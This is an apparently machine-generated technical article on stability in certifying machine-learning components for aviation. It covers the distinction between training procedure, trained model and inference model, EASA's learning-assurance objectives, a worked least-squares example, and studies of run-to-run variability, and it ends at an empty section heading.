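# Stability of training, of the trained model and of deployed inference in the certification of machine-learning systems

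## The training procedure, the trained model and the running program

In the certification of machine-learning systems, stability means that small changes in whatever produces a result change the result only slightly. Engineers apply the term to three things: the procedure that learns from data, the model it produces, and the program that runs on board an aircraft or inside another machine. Any one of these can be stable while another is not. Certification, a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules, therefore depends on knowing which of the three each piece of evidence is about.

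Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines most of the terms in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which anticipates future rules but is not yet definitive guidance. EASA has since released a Proposed Issue 03 for consultation, so some of the wording may change.

### From labelled examples to an executable

Supervised learning builds a function from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a camera image, with the right answer, called the label. The developers choose a family of functions, and the values of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which function in that family is used. A straight line through the origin has one weight, its slope, while a neural network can have billions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the function's outputs are from the labels.

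Training a neural network usually involves chance, because it starts from random weights and processes the training examples in random order. A random-number generator produces these choices from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure, and it produces one model.

After training, the developers freeze the model, which means they stop updating the weights. EASA calls this offline learning, and for now it will not accept systems that keep learning in service. To freeze the model, engineers also turn the weight variables into constants and delete anything needed only for training, such as the gradients used to adjust the weights. They then convert the frozen model into a form that the target computer can run, sometimes with lower-precision arithmetic, and compile it into an executable. The trained model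 is the function before conversion, and the inference model is the executable on the target computer.

A learned component also needs an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which it must work. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff, because helicopters carry no sensor for it. The network uses 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, over 25 time steps at two per second. The ODD sets a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. Extra rules may exclude regions where the data are sparse or the model behaves poorly. Outside the ODD, the component marks its output as invalid. EASA's definition of an ODD is a little wider because it covers the distribution of conditions as well as their ranges.

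All this is used in an assurance argument, a structured claim that a system is acceptable, together with the evidence and reasoning behind it. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), defines assurance as justified confidence that a product or service can be relied upon. For a learned component, the final claim concerns the inference model inside its ODD, because only the inference model runs on the aircraft. Much of the evidence comes from tests on the trained model, and some from studies of the training procedure, so the argument has to link that evidence to the inference model.

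### The chain of three objects

Call the training procedure A. It takes a dataset D and random choices s, and it returns a trained model f:

f = A(D, s)

The trained model f takes an input x and returns an output f(x). Conversion turns f into the inference model g, which runs on real hardware and returns g(x, t) for the same input, where t is the occasion of execution, such as a particular takeoff. If the program is repeatable, the output does not depend on t and can be written g(x).

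Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) take a practical approach in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* and arrive at nearly the same account. They list five factors that affect a model's behaviour: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished model, and the input. If training and inference are both deterministic, these five factors fully determine the behaviour, and only the input changes once the system is in service. The list helps to distinguish the kinds of stability, because most kinds concern the effect of changing one factor while the others stay fixed.

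The objects differ in what they return, which affects how to measure a change. A trained model returns numbers or decisions, which are easy to compare. A training run returns a function. Comparing weights is a poor way to compare two such functions, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. Engineers therefore mostly compare what the models do. For numerical outputs, they can take the largest or the average difference over a set of inputs. For decisions, they can use the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models decide differently. When the two models are successive versions of a product, the disagreement rate is also called churn.

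### What varies and what stays the same

The notation d(a, b) means the size of the difference between a and b, which can be inputs, outputs or whole models. D′ is the dataset D with one example removed or replaced. A prime on any other letter marks a second value of the same thing. The Greek letters are limits that somebody has to choose and justify.

| Property | What varies | What stays the same | Formula |
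|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variability | The seed and other random choices | Data and settings | d(A(D, s), A(D, s′)) |
| Algorithmic stability | One training example | All other data, settings, random choices | d(A(D, s), A(D′, s)) ≤ β |
| Input stability | The input, slightly | The trained model | if d(x, x′) < δ, then d(f(x), f(x′)) < ε |
| Implementation fidelity | The implementation | The input | d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ τ |
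| Execution repeatability | The occasion of execution | The inference model and the input | g(x, t) = g(x, t′) |

The formula for run-to-run variability includes no limit because it defines a quantity to measure, but a developer can set a limit afterwards. For algorithmic stability, a theorist may average over the random choices instead of fixing them. The formula for input stability uses the trained model f, but engineers can test the inference model g in the same way, and the two tests may give different results.

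The formulas do not specify how many inputs they cover. A claim of input stability over a whole ODD means that the formula holds at every x in the ODD, whereas a test checks only selected inputs. For a classifier, the formula cannot hold everywhere, because an arbitrarily small change to an input on the boundary between two classes can change the decision. Agogino and colleagues therefore exempt decision boundaries from the requirement.

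Implementation fidelity has the same gap between claim and test. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) represent the model in the training framework and the model on the target as two separate functions and limit the largest difference between their outputs. In the strictest case, which they call bit-accurate replication, that difference must be zero. But their formula covers only the inputs in a dataset, so passing this strictest check proves that the outputs are equal for those inputs and gives evidence, but not proof, that they are equal for others.

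None of the five stability formulas measures accuracy, because none compares the model's output with the correct answer. A training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the model f(x) = 0 satisfies all five perfectly, even though that model is useless. An assurance argument therefore needs evidence of both stability and accuracy.

The table also does not cover drift, which is a change over time in operating conditions or data that alters a fixed model's performance. The program may return the same output for the same input every time and still do worse each year, because its inputs are no longer the ones its developers planned for.

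### A worked example

Take four examples, with inputs x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and labels y = 2.1, 3.9, 6.2, 7.8, and fit the line y = wx by least squares. The loss is the sum of the squared errors (y − wx)². Setting its derivative to zero gives

w = Σxy / Σx² = 59.7 / 30 = 1.99

The trained model is f(x) = 1.99x, and at x = 4 it returns 7.96.

Changing one label and retraining illustrates algorithmic stability. If the last label changes from 7.8 to 8.8, the numerator rises by 4, so w = 63.7 / 30 = 2.123, and the prediction at x = 4 goes from 7.96 to 8.49. Raising the first label by 1.0 instead moves w only to 2.023, a quarter as far, because that example is at x = 1. Deleting the last example gives w = 28.5 / 14 = 2.036. A limit on algorithmic stability has to cover the most influential example, which a test that disturbs one example at random may miss.

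Input stability can be assessed without retraining the model. If w stays at 1.99 and the sensor misreads x by 0.1, the output changes by 1.99 × 0.1 = 0.199. The change is the same at every x because the model is a straight line. A neural network is nonlinear, so its sensitivity varies with the input.

Suppose the target computer can store weights only in steps of 0.25. It rounds 1.99 to 2.00, so the output at x = 4 becomes 8.00 instead of 7.96. The difference of 0.04 is the implementation error at that input. Training on the altered label gives w = 2.123, which also rounds to 2.00. The two inference models are therefore identical, although the trained models differ noticeably. An engineer who compared only the converted programs would wrongly conclude that the altered label had no effect on training.

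Execution repeatability is trivial in this case because the program does one multiplication, and an ordinary processor returns 8.00 every time. A neural network adds up long series of products. The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms, as Valot and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper. Hardware that changes this order between executions can therefore change the last digits of the output.

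The example cannot show run-to-run variability, because this fit has one answer whatever the seed. The loss is a parabola in w, with a single lowest point. Gradient descent can find that point by repeatedly moving w downhill by a step size times the slope. With a step size of 0.01, each step leaves 40% of the remaining distance to 1.99. Runs started at w = 0 and w = 10 are about 0.001 apart after ten steps, and more steps shrink the gap further. The loss of a neural network has many low regions, and different seeds can lead to different ones. Measuring how much the resulting models differ in practice requires repeated runs.

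### One word, several properties

Gradient descent can also go wrong in a way unrelated to the table. With a step size of 0.04 instead of 0.01, every step in the example overshoots the minimum and ends 40% further from it than it began. The weight swings more and more widely, and the loss grows without limit. This is what many machine-learning researchers mean by "training instability".

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, use the term in that sense. They deliberately disturbed training runs to see whether they recovered. In one experiment, a single spike in the learning rate (the step size) caused an irreversible collapse in PPO, a method for training a system by reward, on a simulated running task. Two other methods, SAC and TD3, did not collapse after the same spike, although all three had earned comparable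 rewards before it. These results are good evidence about whether a run will finish. A certifier cannot use them to judge how far two finished models will differ, since two runs can both go smoothly and produce different models.

In the helicopter paper, Valot and colleagues use "training stability" differently, to mean stability under small changes in the training data, which is close to algorithmic stability. They reserve "inference stability" for resilience to numerical error. Their stability requirement is that, for any input in the allowed range, shifting every normalised input by the smallest step the number format can represent must change the output by less than 0.001. The output scale runs from 0 at the helicopter's empty weight to 1 at its maximum takeoff weight, so the limit is a thousandth of that span. The formula resembles the one for input stability, but its purpose is to keep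 rounding error negligible. The disturbance is far smaller than ordinary sensor noise, so a model could meet the requirement and still react badly to a noisy airspeed reading.

EASA distinguishes the "stability of the learning algorithm", which concerns changes to the training data, from the "stability of the model", which concerns changes to the input. Its notes on how to analyse the learning algorithm are slightly broader than this definition, because they list random initialisation as well as disturbed data as a source of instability. They therefore group algorithmic stability with run-to-run variability, although a study of one need not measure the other.

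The term "robustness" is used even less consistently. Agogino and colleagues found that the aviation documents use it for a limit on how much outputs change when inputs do, for a class decision that stays the same under a bounded change, and for performance that holds up under all foreseeable conditions, including hostile inputs. One document treats robustness and model stability as the same thing. In conventional avionics software, robustness means that a program keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs. The helicopter team's robustness requirement is that the network's internal values and output stay within their specified ranges, to prevent overflow.

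Agogino and colleagues propose that a model is robust when its *intended* behaviour survives a bounded disturbance of the input. The word "intended" makes robustness depend on correctness as well as stability. A runway detector that misses the same runway in a hundred slightly different images has excellent input stability on those images but is not robust by this definition.

The documents use different names for the same objects. EASA's "trained model" is the "inference model" in the NASA report, where the converted program is the "executable inference model". The 2025 paper by Valot and colleagues uses "Training Framework Model" and "Target Model", and the 2026 paper uses "Trained Model" and "Deployed Model". The NASA usage is the most likely to cause confusion, because EASA uses "inference model" for the converted program. If a test record lists the inference model as having passed, the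 result would apply to the converted program for the target computer under EASA's definition, but under NASA's it might come from a run on a developer's workstation before conversion.

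## What certification guidance requires at each stage

The existing rules for airborne software are based on the assumption that people write the requirements and the code, and that an inspector can trace each piece of code to the requirement it implements. The main standard is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. Its requirements are stricter for software whose failure could do more harm, on a scale of design assurance levels from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). A trained network also runs as code, but its behaviour comes almost entirely from weights that are learned in training rather than written by a person.

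### Why tracing requirements to code fails for weights

The code of a neural network that finds runways in camera images is a short routine that multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and repeats this for each layer. The same routine would recognise cats if it were given different weights. An engineer can trace the routine to a requirement such as "execute the network as described", but no one can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "detect a runway from three kilometres in haze".

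Under DO-178C, testers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed, because code that no requirement-based test reaches may do something nobody intended. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Structural coverage still works for the routine that runs the network, but it cannot reveal unintended behaviour that comes from the weights.

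### The W-shaped process

In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight control, published a joint report containing a replacement for the part of the certification process that no longer fits machine learning. EASA called the report a first major step towards "learning assurance", the planned work a developer does to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected.

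Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design and up the right side through verification. The 2020 report keeps the outer ends of that V and puts a second dip in the middle, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps in order:

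1. Developers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the aircraft system.
2. They collect, label and process the data, and divide them into training, validation and test datasets.
3. They choose the metrics, the candidate architectures and the computers for training.
4. They train models and compare them on the validation dataset until one performs best.
5. They evaluate that one model on the test dataset, including its failure cases.
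6. They convert the model for the target computer.
7. They verify the converted program, both as software (execution time, memory) and for accuracy.
8. They check independently that everyone used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. They verify the system requirements in the conventional way.

The follow-up report also corrects the 2020 wording, which could suggest that the cycle of training and comparing models extends into step 5. Cima and colleagues place the whole cycle in step 4, where the developers do not use the test dataset. If a team compares twenty models on the test dataset and keeps the best one, it has partly fitted its choice to those examples, so the chosen model's score is likely to be better than its performance on new data.

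In this sequence, the trained model and the inference model each have their own verification step, but the training procedure does not. EASA later divided the checks on the training procedure between steps 4 and 5, and most of the ambiguities in the guidance concern those checks.

### EASA's objectives by object

Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, which EASA published in March 2024, sets numbered objectives for the stages of the W. Each objective states what the applicant, the company seeking approval, should show. For most objectives, EASA also suggests how to show it, under the heading "anticipated means of compliance". The table covers the objectives that bear on stability. In it, LM stands for learning management and IMP for implementation.

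| Objective | Object | Disturbance | Evidence required | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-07 | Training procedure | None named; the suggested methods resample the data | Evidence that training is reproducible | Whether the seed has to change; how alike the models must be |
| LM-11 | Training procedure | Replaced, noisy or mislabelled data; optionally initialisation, optimisation method or settings | An analysis of stability | Number of runs, measure of difference, limit |
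| LM-12 | Trained model | Input fluctuations, such as sensor noise | Verification across the whole ODD | How many test points cover an ODD |
| LM-13 | Trained model | Adverse conditions, inputs unlike the training data, adversarial inputs | Verification of robustness | Which attacks, and how strong |
| IMP-04 | Trained model during conversion | Conversion and optimisation steps | Validated effect of each step | The tolerance, which the applicant sets |
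| IMP-06 | Inference model against trained model | All transformations together | Verification that defined properties survive | Which properties to define |
| IMP-07 | The two computing platforms | Different hardware, libraries or framework | Assessment of the differences | How large an effect matters |
| IMP-08 | Inference model | None | Performance on the test dataset | How large a drop in performance is acceptable |
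| IMP-09 | Inference model | Input fluctuations, such as sensor noise | Verification across the whole ODD | Repeated execution on one input |
| IMP-10 | Inference model | Adverse conditions, inputs unlike the training data | Verification of robustness | Adversarial inputs |

The objectives contain no numerical limits. Under LM-02, the applicant sets acceptable levels for the model's bias, variance, robustness and stability before training, and the disturbances in the stability tests should be typical of the ODD. For the helicopter weight estimator, that would mean noise of the size its airspeed sensor produces. The LM-02 list does not include the stability of the learning algorithm. The list is open, so an authority can still ask for a limit, but on a literal reading an applicant could meet LM-11 by providing a careful analysis that finds the algorithm very unstable.

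Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives, but that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting them.

LM-04 also concerns the training procedure, although stability is not its subject. It requires a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error in training and its expected error in operation. The limit has to hold with high probability over the datasets that the developers might have drawn. One formula that EASA quotes is

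gap < √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model family is. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the limit comes to 0.23. A model with 2% error in training could then have up to 25% in service. Bringing the limit down to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA concedes that such limits are often too large for neural networks, and suggests using a large test dataset in the meantime. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, 10,000 independent test examples fix one model's error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The second figure is far more useful, but it concerns a single trained model and gives no assurance about the next model from the same procedure.

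For the trained model, EASA asks for wider coverage of stability than of performance. Under LM-16, which closes the learning stage, performance tests have to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. The helicopter network has 14 parameters and therefore 91 pairs. Stability checks have to cover the whole ODD, which no finite set of tests can do point by point. Mathematical proof could in principle cover the points that tests miss, but EASA observes that formal methods currently work only locally, around chosen inputs. It still considers them useful for finding adversarial inputs, which applicants could then add to the training data before retraining. Retraining may well improve robustness, but it also produces a different trained model, so the applicant has to repeat the LM-12 and LM-13 tests, and perhaps build a new test dataset.

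### Conversion and the target computer

Under EASA's guidance, a change to the finished model goes back to the learning stage under LM-06 if it affects the model's behaviour, as pruning (deleting weights) or quantisation (storing them with lower precision) may. The applicant verifies the altered model there. A change that does not affect behaviour can stay in the implementation stage under IMP-04. EASA's examples of changes allowed at that stage include fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd algorithms, which compute the layers of an image network with fewer multiplications.

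Fixed-point arithmetic also rounds numbers, so it can have a similar effect to quantisation. Whether a conversion counts as a change depends on the tolerance that the applicant sets under IMP-01 for comparing the two models. In the straight-line example, rounding the weight from 1.99 to 2.00 moved the output at x = 4 by 0.04. This counts as no change if the tolerance is 0.05, but the model must be verified again if the tolerance is 0.01. An authority reviewing the conversion should therefore first ask where the tolerance came from and whether an error of that size matters to the aircraft.

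IMP-06 then covers the whole path from trained model to executable. The applicant lists the properties that should be preserved and shows that no step has "adversely altered" them, so stability is covered only if the applicant lists it. EASA mentions two ways to show this, which are running both models on the same test dataset and comparing the results, or using formal methods.

IMP-07 addresses differences between the platform used for training and the one used to verify the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries. It does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the inference model running on the target platform. This exemption is sensible because tests on the target hardware already include its effects. It also fits Bezzecchi and colleagues' finding that EASA's guidance favours relying as little as possible on the training environment. Under LM-03,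 applicants must qualify that environment only to the extent that they claim certification credit from it.

The guidance for the inference model omits two items that it includes for the trained model. First, the means of compliance for IMP-10 leave out the adversarial cases included for LM-13. Tests on the trained model are not enough, because an input that fools it may not fool the converted model, and rounding may create new adversarial inputs. Second, IMP-12 lacks the final check in its counterpart, LM-16, that the stability tests covered the whole ODD, even though IMP-09 requires tests throughout the ODD.

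### Changed data and changed seeds in LM-11

LM-11 leaves random initialisation optional, as one of the sources that "may also be considered" besides changes to the data. An applicant could therefore fix the seed and vary only the data, without measuring how much models differ from seed to seed. If training is stable under small data changes but unstable across seeds, the analysis would miss the larger source of instability.

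The opposite mistake is to change the data and the seed at once. Suppose a team removes 100 examples, retrains with a new seed, and finds that the two models disagree on 5% of inputs. The team has measured d(A(D, s), A(D′, s′)), where D′ is now the reduced dataset, and this mixes the effect of removing the examples with the effect of changing the seed. If two runs on the full dataset with different seeds also disagree on 5%, the missing examples may have made no difference. The team needs those extra runs as a baseline, but LM-11 does not mention one.

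LM-11 lists hyperparameter tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate, alongside random initialisation. The two raise different problems because a developer chooses the settings once and can record them, whereas a new seed introduces random variation that the developer did not intend to affect the result. A training procedure that produces different models at different learning rates may still be repeatable at the chosen one.

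### Two meanings of variance

LM-07 uses "variance" in the statistical sense, meaning the spread of a learning method's predictions over different training datasets. It tells the applicant to choose a model family flexible enough to fit the task but not so flexible that variance becomes high, "in order to ensure reproducibility". The methods it suggests for estimating variance, such as k-fold sampling and bootstrapping, all retrain on different selections of the data. They give good evidence of sensitivity to data, but none requires a change of seed, so they don't show whether training on the same data would give a similar model again.

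LM-08 requires the applicant to show that the selected model's variance meets the limit set under LM-02. The means of compliance define this variance as the statistical variance of the "in-sample error", the error on the training data. For one selected model, the natural reading is the spread of its errors across training examples. This differs from the variation between models trained on different datasets, and one can be low when the other is high.

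In the four-point example, the line y = 1.99x misses the labels by 0.11, −0.08, 0.23 and −0.16, so the variance of its errors is about 0.024. A cubic curve has four adjustable coefficients and can pass exactly through all four points, so its errors and their variance are zero. The cubic is therefore the better model by the LM-08 measure. Raising the last label by 1.0 and refitting both models moves the line's prediction at x = 5, just outside the data, by 0.67 and the cubic's by 4.0. The cubic's LM-08 variance is still zero, because the refitted curve passes exactly through the new points too.

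Large neural networks can behave like the cubic, since many can fit their training data almost perfectly. In that case, a low LM-08 figure does not show that the training procedure is stable. An applicant can avoid this misreading by reporting the LM-08 figure and the spread across training runs under separate names, and by setting the LM-02 limit on the spread.

### The missing repeat in IMP-09

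The means of compliance for IMP-09 repeat those for LM-12 almost word for word, with "inference model" in place of "trained model". This makes sense for input stability, which conversion could damage. But the inference model can also return different outputs for the same input, which the trained model, as a mathematical function, cannot do. No IMP objective explicitly requires running one input several times and comparing the results.

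Suppose a timing fault between parallel processes corrupts one output in 10,000. A test that runs each of 5,000 images once has about a 61% chance of missing the fault. If the fault appears, it looks like an ordinary misdetection, so the engineers may look for the cause in the training data.

Under IMP-05, EASA applies the existing standards for software, hardware and multicore processors to the inference model. It warns that those standards do not account for features of graphics processors, such as "non-deterministic pipelining", that can cause such faults, and concludes that these processors will need separate guidance. Until that exists, an applicant would do well to add a repeated-execution test to the IMP-09 evidence, because the test takes little extra work there.

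### The rules in preparation

Two formal texts are meant to follow the Concept Paper, one of which is a set of EASA specifications. These appear in draft in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The NPA covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace reported at the time that the public consultation would last three months and that a second NPA would follow in 2026, applying this general framework to the separate branches of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the regulator as moving toward such domain-specific requirements.

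The specifications will probably keep the separation into training procedure, trained model and inference model, because EASA's terms of reference make Issue 02 the basis for the rulemaking. EASA's official summary describes a general framework for trustworthy AI without listing individual objectives, so it does not show whether LM-11 or IMP-09 will remain in their present form. Applicants could also comment on the wording during the consultation on Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which closed on 12 August 2026. That issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Chance plays a larger part in such training, so a clear rule on seeds becomes more pressing.

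The other text is an industry standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together, designated ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In a 2025 presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the drafting committee reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and worked use cases are planned for mid-2027.

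The first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, up to design assurance level C. In its slides, the committee separates the deployed program from the learning that produced it, stating that "Once deployed, an ML model is software" and is either correct or incorrect. The slides give the number of objectives in the draft but do not list them, so it is uncertain whether the standard also separates the training procedure from the trained model. The committee also classes graphics processors as "random hardware", meaning parts that can break down by chance. A processor that adds numbers in a varying order is working as designed, so it has not broken down. If the final standard keeps this treatment, execution repeatability could again go uncovered, in a gap between two sets of rules.

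The FAA has no comparable list of objectives and settles questions case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first agreed method was for a small Collins Aerospace network, at assurance level D, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results for the trained model. The FAA applies its existing processes wherever they are adequate, presumably including its software rules for the converted program.

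### Other sectors

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act leaves civil aviation largely to the sector's own legislation, and that NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the chapter section that contains Article 15. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. These requirements apply to the complete system in use. The article addresses training mainly in relation to attacks that poison the data and feedback loops in systems that keep learning. It does not require a developer to train twice and compare the models.

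ISO/IEC 24029 is a narrower international standard on the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to prove properties of a network over a stated range of inputs. Such a proof is evidence about the trained model, of the kind that LM-12 and LM-13 call for. It applies to the inference model only if it also accounts for the target computer's arithmetic.

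Of these documents, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), for road vehicles, is closest in breadth to EASA's guidance. It covers datasets, verification of the AI system, confidence in the development tools and measures during operation. It also calls for the manufacturer to connect these in an assurance argument. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles of good machine-learning practice in 2025. They focus on the device's performance in clinical conditions and on monitoring it after release, and treat retraining as a risk for the manufacturer to manage.

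## How much repeated training runs differ

Training a neural network twice on the same data with the same settings almost always produces two different models. Their accuracy may differ by only a fraction of a percentage point while they disagree on a tenth or more of the inputs. EASA leaves the choice of measure open, so an applicant could report the small difference in accuracy and never measure the disagreement.

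### Where the randomness enters

Chance affects a training run at several points:

1. The program draws the initial weights at random, often from a bell curve.
2. Before each epoch, meaning each pass through the training data, it shuffles the examples and deals them into small batches. Each batch produces one update of the weights, so a new order sends the weights along a different path.
3. Data augmentation alters each example at random, for instance by flipping or cropping an image, to add variety.
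4. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each update, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them.
5. The graphics processor does its additions in parallel, so their order can vary between runs.
6. Software libraries may offer several routines for the same operation. Some libraries time the candidates at the start and keep the fastest, so the choice can depend on the hardware.

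In training, as in a finished model, the order of additions can affect the result because of rounding. The common 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Adding 1 a second time also changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) summarises a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues that separated algorithmic factors, such as initial weights and dropout, from implementation factors, such as parallel arithmetic. Algorithmic factors caused up to 10.8% variation in accuracy, even after Pham's team removed the weaker models. Implementation factors alone caused up to 2.9% variation in overall accuracy and up to 52.4% in accuracy on a single class.

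In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. For each source of variation between runs, they did 100 training runs in which only that source varied. Two models disagreed on average on 10.7% of the test images when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.5% when only the arithmetic in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, varied. When all the sources varied at once, the figure was again 10.7%.

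### How a rounding error becomes a different model

To explain why such unequal disturbances have equal effects, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest disturbance that would have the same effect. They trained two networks that were identical except for one weight in the first layer, which they changed by one step in its last binary digit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Their accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both had reached about 90% and were 0.12 points apart. Over 100 runs with one-bit changes, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the images, almost as often as models with entirely different starting weights.

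In the straight-line example, gradient descent narrowed the gap between two runs at every step, but in a deep network the gap can grow. Slightly different weights give a slightly different gradient, which can push the weights further apart. With batches of 512 images, one epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 98 updates. If the gap grew by 18% per update, it would be about ten million times larger after one epoch, enough to turn a difference in the tenth decimal place into one in the third.

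Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes did not grow in linear models and altered no test predictions, but they did grow in models with one hidden layer. The very start of training is not especially sensitive. When they trained runs identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let them diverge, the final spread was nearly as large as when the runs diverged from the start.

This explains why the effects of different sources of randomness are not additive. Any disturbance that reaches the weights triggers roughly the full effect, so removing one source while others remain achieves little. According to Coakley and Gundersen, Zhuang and colleagues also concluded in 2022 that controlling randomness is worthwhile only if developers do it at every level of the hardware and software.

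The rule did not hold on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, where one-bit changes produced disagreement on 0.30% of inputs, compared with 0.56% when all sources of randomness were active. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the one-bit result on CIFAR-10 but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Jordan also cites earlier studies that contradict each other on whether initial weights or data order matters more.

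### Why fixing the seed may not fix the weights

A seed controls only the choices that come from a random-number generator, so it does not control the order of parallel additions. Developers can only switch that variation off, which slowed cuDNN by about 15% in Summers and Dinneen's tests.

Training runs may differ even when the developer sets every seed. Okoe-Mensah (2026), in *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap*, studied classifiers that help reviewers find relevant medical abstracts, and measured the share of reading that a classifier saves while still finding 95% of the relevant articles. Seven runs with the same code, data and explicit seeds gave values up to 0.144 apart on the same portion of the data. Disabling one suspect library in two of the runs made no clear difference. Okoe-Mensah suspects that the explicit seeding did not fully control how the software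 initialised a layer. The variation is surprising because the classifier was a logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. Runs that reached that point would agree, so training presumably stopped short of it, or the automatic choice of settings varied.

For their own study, Coakley and Gundersen restricted the software to deterministic routines and made it stop with an error where none existed. They also turned off the automatic selection of routines, seeded every random number generator and ran everything in the same packaged software environment. To check that the machines in their cluster behaved alike, they trained for one epoch on each with the same seed and compared the accuracy. Comparing the weights bit by bit would be a stricter check, because two different models can have the same accuracy.

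Making a training run repeatable leaves the procedure as sensitive as before. The fixed seed selects one of the many models that the procedure can produce. If the manufacturer retrains five years later on a new processor with a newer library, the same seed may well produce a different one.

### What a hundred seeds reveal

Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, for a total of 18,600 training runs. They trained image classifiers and models that forecast time series such as road traffic, weather and the temperature of electrical transformers. Most of their analysis covers 122 of the experiments, 28 on images and 94 on forecasting.

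They define robustness as little or no variation in performance under the noise of training, and measure it by the spread of the 100 scores, the symmetry of their distribution and the number of outliers. This robustness is a property of the training procedure, whereas the robustness that EASA requires under LM-13 is a property of one trained model. The measures also use only the scores, so a procedure that scored exactly 90% on every run would count as perfectly robust even if each run failed on different images.

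The range between the best and worst run varied widely between experiments. A 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 averaged 91.2% accuracy with a range of 1.2 points. A 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, averaged 67.9% with a range of 6.6 points. Neither model size nor, for images, average accuracy reliably predicted the range. The length of training mattered more, but longer training did not always narrow the range. The 20-layer network's range shrank from 11 points after 10 epochs to 1.2 after 200. Autoformer, one of the forecasting models, got worse on average with more training, and its range tripled over ten epochs. Stopping near the best average score usually gave a narrow range as well.

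Starting from weights already trained on other data can reduce the differences between runs. On a set of flower photographs, a small image network averaged 61.6% accuracy when it started from random weights, with a range of 5 points across runs, and 98.0% when it started from pretrained weights, with a range of 1.9 points.

Of the 122 distributions, 71 failed a standard test for a bell-shaped curve (12 of the 28 for images and 59 of the 94 for forecasting). Of the 39 that departed substantially from that shape, 37 were in forecasting. If all 28 image distributions were bell-shaped, a test at the 5% level would fail one or two of them. Coakley and Gundersen see no systematic departure for images because 12 of 28 is not more than half, but that benchmark is too generous.

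Coakley and Gundersen counted a run as an outlier if its score fell outside the middle half of the 100 scores by more than one and a half times the width of that middle half. A bell-shaped distribution would give about 0.5 outliers per hundred runs on each side. The image classifiers trained from random weights had 1.0 unusually bad runs per hundred, and the forecasting models had 2.8. Coakley and Gundersen suggest that the image models had fewer because regularisation techniques, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, are better developed for them, but they did not test this.

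The definition of an outlier is relative, so the counts do not measure how bad the bad runs were. One small forecasting model, predicting transformer temperatures, had 14 outliers on the bad side, but its best and worst runs differed by only 0.5% of its average error. The 56-layer network on CIFAR-100 had one outlier, although its scores ranged over 6.6 points. A certifier should therefore ask for the scores as well as the count. Even the scores would describe models the procedure might have produced and would not measure the risk from the model used in flight.

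### How much of the spread is test-set noise

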